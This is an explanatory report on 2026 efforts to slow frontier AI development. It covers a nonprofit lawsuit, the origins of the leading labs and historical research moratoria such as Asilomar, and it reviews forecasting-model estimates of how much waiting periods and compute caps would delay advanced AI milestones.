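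The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, endangering other people's computer systems and violating the state's policy of promoting safe AI. A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna that an organisation can meet the requirement this way, so the groups' claim that they can sue has some basis.

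A court order would bind five leading American rivals at the same time and would not need an antitrust exemption, so it would avoid two problems that have blocked voluntary slowdowns. But it would not bind Microsoft or Chinese developers. The judge would also have to define "more capable", although the companies themselves have struggled to measure capability, and decide whether future risks justify halting an industry before trial.

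State governments are trying narrower versions. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The hackings had already given it a reason to pause, so it is hard to attribute the decision to the lawsuit. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

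The nonprofits' main evidence is what the companies' leaders have said about the danger, including Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". If the case succeeds, those warnings will have helped to stop development. But even an unsuccessful case could give executives a reason to stop warning the public, since lawyers will advise against statements that a plaintiff can quote.

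## Historical cases of warnings that sped research up or held it back

Warnings about AI helped to create some of the companies now facing a lawsuit in which their executives' later warnings are evidence. In other fields, scientists' warnings have slowed research for anywhere from months to decades.

### Fear of Google and the start of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would earn what start-ups pay. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which became public through litigation between the two men.

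Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Musk feared what its founder, Demis Hassabis, might do with advanced AI. In 2017, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship." He added that OpenAI's other leaders shared the worry, according to The Tech Emails Files, an index of exhibits from the court case. The rivalry was also commercial from the beginning. In December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers" and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to The Verge Today (2024).

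*Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that critics often dismiss such fears as marketing. This explains the emails poorly, because no customer was meant to read them. Altman had a reason to stress the danger, since he wanted money from a man known to fear AI. But three months earlier, he had written on his public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

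### What the founders remember and what they wrote down

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes Altman's statement that Yudkowsky was also "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

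*How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) independently supports the claim about DeepMind. It traces how Yudkowsky inspired one of the company's founders and helped connect DeepMind with the investor Peter Thiel. Few investors would have considered such a company at the time, so an introduction to a willing one mattered more than it would today. According to Fortune (2025), Altman recalls that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that pursuing it could ruin a career.

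The claim about OpenAI rests more on Altman's memory. In his 2015 email, he gave Google as the reason for starting it and did not mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's influence may have been indirect, since Hagey reports that Thiel and Altman discussed DeepMind's progress before OpenAI existed. If so, Yudkowsky, who feared AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and DeepMind's success then frightened others into founding a competitor.

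Anthropic's founding followed a similar pattern. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They have since said that they wanted to develop AI according to their own ideas about safety, but they said so later and with a company to defend, so this is weaker evidence than emails written at the time. The source of the money is easier to establish. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first investment round of $124 million. Sutskever also left OpenAI, in 2024, and founded Safe Superintelligence.

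### AI without these founders

Other people would probably have built similar systems if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, and researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. Epoch AI has found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded. That trend does not suggest that OpenAI changed the growth rate, though a trend fitted to a few models a year could miss a shift of several months.

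OpenAI more plausibly affected when companies bet heavily on large language models and when the public could use them. Google had a conversational model in 2021 but didn't release it to the general public until ChatGPT put it under competitive pressure. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited another year or more, and investors would have had less reason to fund its rivals. Nobody can measure that delay, but if the founding of OpenAI brought the frontier forward by just one year, it outweighed more than eight six-week delays like the one Anthropic announced in 2026.

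The founders could reply that it matters which companies lead, as well as the date. Companies whose leaders worry about AI have hired safety researchers, published safety policies and let in outside evaluators, and an unworried company might have done none of this. But in the race models, danger generally rises with the number of competitors, and each of these founders added one. Altman's whole argument also assumed that nobody could stop AI. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* calls such claims misleading, and people who act on them help make them true.

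### Whether talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that believes it is in a winner-takes-all contest has reason to hurry and to distrust its rival, which gives the rival reason to do the same.

An example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, shows how expecting a race could help cause one. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both go slowly. Let survival under your own country's leadership be worth 1. If the rival is racing, winning is worth 0.5 and letting the rival win is worth at most 0.4, so your country should race. If the rival is going slowly, racing is still worth 0.5, but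 going slowly is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future. Going slowly is then better if a shared future is worth more than about 0.56. In that case, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so a government that keeps announcing that its rival will never slow down may bring about the race it predicts.

But as Carlsmith acknowledges, this reasoning fails if one side does not believe in the danger. A leader who puts the risk at 1% on every path will race whatever the rival does, and gentler language will not change that. The rivalry may also cause the talk, rather than the other way around. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) recounts that President Trump and Chinese state media both used the language of rivalry against Amodei's proposal in September 2026, but they might have opposed it anyway.

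The Manhattan Project is the best-documented case of a warning that sped up the development of what it warned about. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. At first the letter led only to a small committee. The large American programme came after a British report concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. In late 1944, American investigators discovered that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat left the project once he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued without the fear that had justified it.

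### The moratorium on gene splicing

The most famous case of a warning holding research back comes from biology. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The alarm began in 1971, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Mertz gave it up, and Berg eventually agreed.

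By 1973, researchers had found much easier ways to make recombinant DNA. In July 1974, Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer only two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that used genes from animal viruses. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) says that the moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists disliked it. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that one commercial supplier enclosed a notice with its enzymes telling buyers not to use them for the deferred experiments.

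In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed that some experiments were hazardous but not on which ones. Berg recalled that the debate turned when somebody suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade, which gave participants an option between a ban and complete freedom. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Peterson reports that a lawyer's talk on liability for accidents also helped.

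The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules. At the strictest level, researchers had to work behind airlocks and shower before leaving. For some experiments, they had to use bacteria weakened so that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. The NIH had no power to regulate science, but it paid for most of this research and could withdraw the money.

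| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg and colleagues call for the moratorium |
| February 1975 | The Asilomar conference recommends resuming most work with precautions |
| June 1976 | The NIH issues rules for the research it funds |
| January 1979 | Revised rules exempt many experiments and ease precautions for others |
| January 1980 | The NIH eases precautions for many experiments with the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, used in about 80% of studies |
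| July 1981 | The NIH exempts research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | The NIH keeps the remaining rules mandatory, after its advisers vote for this by 17 to 3 |

The later dates come from Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). The moratorium lasted seven months if it ended with the Asilomar conference, or almost two years if it ended when the NIH issued its rules. The rules for the most common experiments, those using *E. coli* K-12, lasted about five years, but the NIH greatly eased them after two and a half. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* concludes that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly.

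### Evidence, money and the end of the rules

The rules loosened partly because the danger turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, thought they needed revision within six months. He says in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. But the NIH had set no procedure for changing the rules, and the revision took until January 1979. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the new version moved the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions.

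Money was the other influence. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, four months after its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, signed the letter calling for a moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. By 1977, several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher cloned rat insulin genes using a ring of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

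The rules covered natural genes from animals and viruses, so Genentech legally avoided them by building an artificial insulin gene from chemicals. It had bacteria producing human insulin by September 1978. Arthur Riggs, one of the scientists involved, later said the controversy had changed their plan. Walter Gilbert, a rival at Harvard, had to take his work to a high-security laboratory in Britain. The warnings therefore influenced who made human insulin first and how, but it still arrived four years after the moratorium began.

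The scientists also held back because they feared that politicians would otherwise regulate them more harshly. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. AI companies have a similar incentive to offer audits, though Berg's group gave up experiments its own members wanted to do.

### Edited embryos and other resisted technologies

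Scientists copied the Asilomar procedure when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it feasible to alter human embryos. *Trust in Science* notes that informal discussions again led to a published call for restraint and then to a larger conference. In December 2015, an international summit declared it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos before the method was safe and society broadly agreed to its use.

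In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite warnings against doing so. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it. Warnings and bans did not stop He, but they seem to have kept an industry from forming so far. Investors may change that, since the American start-up Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million for research on embryo editing.

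*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines three technologies that people resisted despite their apparent value: nuclear power, the deliberate infection of volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, yet opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Safety rules made American nuclear plants up to ten times as expensive to build. Limits on the use of nuclear power also slowed its development, because with fewer plants under construction, engineers learned more slowly how to make them cheaper.

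Scientists had the most influence while a field was young and small. Their taboo on geoengineering research was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts' greatest doubt about its cases is that the benefits, worth trillions of dollars, were spread across society. A company that could not have captured those benefits was never strongly tempted, so its restraint is weak evidence of how companies that could capture them would act.

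### Conditions that AI shares and lacks

| Condition | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small field whose leaders knew each other | Many laboratories and clinics | A few leading companies, with followers months behind |
| Commercial reward | Still a prospect | Small so far | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
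| Cost of entry | Low for a biology laboratory | Low | Very high at the frontier |
| Visibility of violations | Colleagues talked and published their methods | A pregnancy needs parents and doctors | Data centres are visible, but not what runs on them |
| Agreement among experts | Leading researchers backed a short pause | Broad agreement that it is too early | Divided over the pace |
| Military value | Possible, but a treaty banned biological weapons | Little | High |

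AI research is easier to restrain than the biological research was in two ways. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model, and they all depend on a small number of chip suppliers, which Carlsmith considers a significant source of leverage. The 1974 moratorium held, even though any good molecular biology laboratory could have broken it, because researchers depended on the same funder and on the good opinion of colleagues who would read their papers. Frontier AI companies raise their own money and keep many of their methods secret, so they are much less exposed to either pressure.

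Commercial reward is probably the most important difference. Berg wrote in 2004 that the Asilomar model would fail on newer controversies, partly because of economic self-interest. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes a similar argument about AI, saying that commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific rivals may. The history of recombinant DNA is better evidence for this than a comparison between different technologies, because the field and many of the researchers stayed the same. Those researchers observed a voluntary moratorium in 1974, but within three years some were breaking or avoiding official rules in a race for insulin. The comparison is imperfect, since confidence in the technique's safety grew over the same period.

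Military value also weakens restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the conference, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which states negotiated. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme. Neither scientists' opinions nor a formal ban stopped a government that expected a military advantage and thought it could hide the work.

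AI may also require stricter restraint than earlier technologies did. AI Impacts notes that the risks of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, so a norm that most countries follow removes most of the danger. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a norm that most developers follow might not be enough. The organisms feared at Asilomar did not appear, so the case is no evidence that scientists and companies would keep to strict rules for decades if the danger were real and the profits large.

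### Why the cases give no success rate

AI Impacts chose its cases because people had resisted the technology. Its wider list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, adds more than ten plausible examples that AI Impacts has not investigated, including human genetic engineering and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Such a list can show that restraint is possible, but not how often warnings work, because it leaves out every technology that went ahead despite them.

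A random sample of five cases would not help much either. If warnings had worked in three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as success. Asilomar succeeded if the aim was to prevent accidents and keep the public's trust, but failed if the aim was to slow the technology substantially. It also failed if the aim was to let the public decide how to use genetic engineering, because the organisers kept that subject off the agenda.

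## Simulations of how much a slowdown would delay AI

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI by adding a measure such as a waiting period to a computer model of AI research, running the model with and without it, and comparing the dates at which AI reaches a given level. These simulations assume that advocates have already succeeded in getting the measure adopted. Most of the recent estimates come from one model by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

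### How the model works

The model simulates research at the leading AI company. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, the inputs are computing power and labour, which comes from both people and AI systems. Labour includes coding, which gets experiments running, and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In outline:

research effort = research taste × number of experiments

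growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / difficulty

Software gets harder to improve as it gets better, because researchers find the easy ideas first. But better software also raises effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and gives it better research taste, and this increases research effort. Progress accelerates only if research effort grows faster than difficulty. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes further gains twice as hard to find. If each doubling also triples research effort, efficiency will grow one and a half times as fast as before. If it raises effort by only half, growth will slow by a quarter.

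The model tracks several milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) has the research taste of the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do nearly all white-collar work.
- *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

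In 2026, the AI Futures Project added a simulation of the leading company's training run. A better algorithm now improves the company's AI only after the company has trained a model with it. This change made very fast progress less likely in the simulations and let the forecasters test policies that restrict compute.

### The projected delays

The day after Amodei published his second essay on pacing, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave the project's estimates for the measures in the essay. Gould and Bostock (2026) then ran the same model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Two weeks earlier, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) had proposed capping the share of compute that companies use for capability research.

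| Measure | Projected delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days to ASI | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 2 months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI | Lifland |
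| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to ASI | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, so the delay in any single run can be much shorter or longer. Larsen and Dean call their figure a rough estimate.

### Why a late training run costs only days

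Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by at least six weeks but did not stop its other research. During such a delay, researchers keep using the models they already have and continue to find better algorithms. The postponed run uses those algorithms, so the new model arrives late but is better than it would have been on the original date. The lasting loss is the help the new model would have given researchers during the six weeks. If it would have made research 5 to 7% faster, the company loses 5 to 7% of 42 days, or about two to three days.

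Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The true figure depends on how fully a company catches up after a pause. In one extreme described in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, the company might catch up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it might resume at its old rate, so a six-week pause would delay it by six weeks. AI Impacts expects an outcome in between. The simulation is close to the first extreme because only the training run stops. A halt to all capability research would be closer to the second.

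The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits but expect less from them than from other measures. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a SAR. Researchers would also keep discovering algorithms that companies could not use in pretraining until somebody relaxed or broke the limit. Companies could then use them all at once and quickly make up much of the lost time. Forecasters call this stored-up progress an *overhang*. Companies could also cheat, since a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but might still be extremely capable.

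### Why a waiting period costs more than its own length

Gould and Bostock say the delay is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind the new one. But the rule applies to every new model, so research always runs at roughly the speed it would have reached 14 days earlier without the rule.

Suppose AI makes research 1% faster each day. With a 14-day waiting period, research is then about 14% slower than it would have been, so the company loses about a seventh of a day every day. If we add up these losses until AI reaches a milestone, we get an approximate formula:

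delay ≈ waiting period × ln(research speed at the milestone / research speed at the start)

If research becomes ten times as fast on the way to the milestone, the natural logarithm of the speedup is 2.3, so a 14-day waiting period delays the milestone by about 32 days. If AI doesn't speed up research at all, the waiting period causes no delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little to lose from the rule.

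The formula is much cruder than the simulation, but it explains why later milestones slip further. A 60-day waiting period delays SAR by about two months, TED-AI by about three and a half, and ASI by a little over four. Gould and Bostock's figures are therefore consistent with Lifland's. Most of the difference probably comes from measuring the delay at a later milestone, and some may come from different parameter values.

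Longer waiting periods delay ASI less per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's simulations, each day of a 14-day waiting period delays ASI by 2.6 days, compared with 2.1 days for a 60-day period. A long waiting period slows the acceleration of AI progress, so the older model falls behind more slowly.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Adding up six waiting periods of 14 days gives a delay of 84 days, and he finds the promise hopelessly inadequate. The modelled delay is less than half that long, because research continues while the company waits.

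### Why limits on research compute do more

Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them. The company would then move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work. In their made-up example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to capability research and 19% to serving customers.

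Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 64% to the proposed cap of 15% would leave less than a quarter of the original research compute. This would affect algorithms, post-training and AI labour as well as pretraining, because they all need chips, and researchers could not avoid the cut by using last month's model. If progress rises with the square root of research compute, progress would slow by about half. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the computing power of AI chips sold, the company would take about 19 months to regain its old research compute. A delay of about a year is plausible, though the 64% figure does not describe a real company.

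*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the view that limits on compute have large effects. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. An ability expected in three years would then take six. This result depends on algorithmic progress slowing along with compute. The paper tested part of its theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found the same roughly linear relation between the logarithms of training compute and task length in both. The model leaves out the possibility that AI could keep improving its own software without more compute, so it may overestimate the delay.

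A fixed cap on research compute delays progress mostly early on, while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. A waiting period has more effect then, and the project has suggested one that would allow companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

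Enforcement is difficult too, because much safety research also improves capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count any work with capability benefits as capability research, but they admit there are many edge cases. The project's earlier proposal would have required companies to publish most of their safety research. A company would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, since its competitors would get the results too. But the rule might discourage researchers from running safety tests on the company's best secret methods.

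A compute cap creates an overhang as well. A company that had switched its chips to serving customers could switch them back as soon as the cap ended, so a lasting policy would have to replace the cap. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want to use it to negotiate such a policy.

### The hope for an extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment work. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay TED-AI by about a month, and a 90-day one by less than half a year. Only the compute cap's delay reaches a year, the low end of Amodei's range.

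If we extend Lifland's estimates in a straight line, a waiting period would have to last almost eight months to delay TED-AI by a year. The actual period would probably have to be longer, since each extra day adds less delay than the one before.

However, these projections cover only the waiting period. Amodei's proposed law would also let an agency lengthen that period substantially and let the government block dangerous models. A long block could gain far more time than the waiting period, but its length would depend on officials' decisions, which the model cannot predict. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

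### What an American slowdown would do to China's position

The usual objection to a slowdown is that China would carry on and take the lead. A ChinaTalk analysis disputes this on the grounds that Chinese companies would have less to copy if American ones slowed down. It compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It assumes that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones.

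In the first of two kinds of slowdown the analysis considers, American companies restrict their compute or their use of AI in research. They lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability requires multiplying compute. The formula for converting compute into months of lead gives a similar answer. If American companies have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones and cut the share they use for research from 64% to 15%, their advantage in research compute falls to a factor of about 3.7. Their potential lead then shrinks from 13 months to about six. If Chinese companies could still close half of that gap by distillation, about three months would remain. This assumes that Chinese companies don't change how they divide their compute.

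In the other scenario, American companies develop models at full speed but release them six months later. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or widen.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely. The United States could therefore gain about a year by acting alone, which is again the low end of Amodei's range. A second year would probably require China to slow down too, or American companies to give up their lead.

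Both estimates depend on Chinese companies remaining followers. Epoch AI says that copying innovations and training on a rival's outputs mainly help a company catch up. To overtake the leader, it has to improve its own algorithms and data faster. A company that has caught up is in a better position to do that, so the risk of Chinese companies taking the lead grows towards the end of a long American slowdown. However, if American companies used the slowdown to secure their models, China might steal less, and the American lead at more dangerous levels of capability could be larger than if they had raced.

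### How far to trust the projections

Small changes to the model can move its predicted dates by more than any of the proposed policies would. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant that divides research taste into two skills: judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at larger scale, and judging whether the result has any real value. The second is harder to train because researchers cannot easily measure it. Reducing that skill's improvement from 3 standard deviations a year to 0.5 delayed TED-AI by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029.

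The AI Futures Project says that only some of its forecast's parameters come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In a simpler version of the forecast, the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles every few months until they work about 20 times as fast as they would without AI, which is roughly when an Automated Coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guesses that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast and that the doubling time is five months, which would put the Automated Coder about 21 months away. If AI made them only 4% faster, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it would be more than three and a half years away. If they were already four times as fast, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it would be about 13 months away.

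The forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025, the project's model predicted full automation of coding in about 2032. By November 2026, its median forecast for TED-AI, a much more advanced milestone, was July 2027, according to ronbodkin. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 slightly below 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration can move the dates greatly.

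The projected delays are probably more reliable than the dates, because each delay is the difference between two runs of the same model. If a milestone is a year later in both runs, the delay can stay the same. The time gained from a waiting period depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research, which is disputed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own economic model and found that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, waiting periods would delay AI less than the simulations suggest, but AI would also be less likely to advance faster than safety research.

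The forecasters want a slowdown, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirm their views. It isn't obvious whether such a bias would lengthen or shorten the simulated delays. Strong feedback makes AI look more urgent but also makes Anthropic's waiting period look more useful. Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their results are not independent confirmation.

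The largest omission is politics, because the project's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention. If public anger or an accident would have slowed companies, some of the delay credited to a new rule would have happened without it. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that a 60- to 90-day waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company might describe a new model as a minor update to avoid the waiting period, or lobby to end the rule when a rival came close. But other countries might copy a rule that worked, which would lengthen the delay.

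### Measurements that would help

Anthropic's 14-day experiment could provide some of the missing data. If embedded evaluators recorded the pace of research before and after each new model became available to capability researchers, they could estimate how much the model helped. A large jump in pace would mean waiting periods gain a lot of time. The comparison would be rough, since researchers might save their most ambitious work for the new model.

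Verified figures on how companies divide their compute would replace the invented 64% and show how much a 15% cap would cut. Companies could also test how strongly progress depends on compute by giving similar research teams different amounts and comparing their progress.

Research taste needs better tests too. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 had matched expert humans on research tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. But ronbodkin's 20-month figure depends on judgement that such tasks don't test. To measure that judgement, researchers would have to follow AI-chosen projects long enough to see whether the results were valuable.
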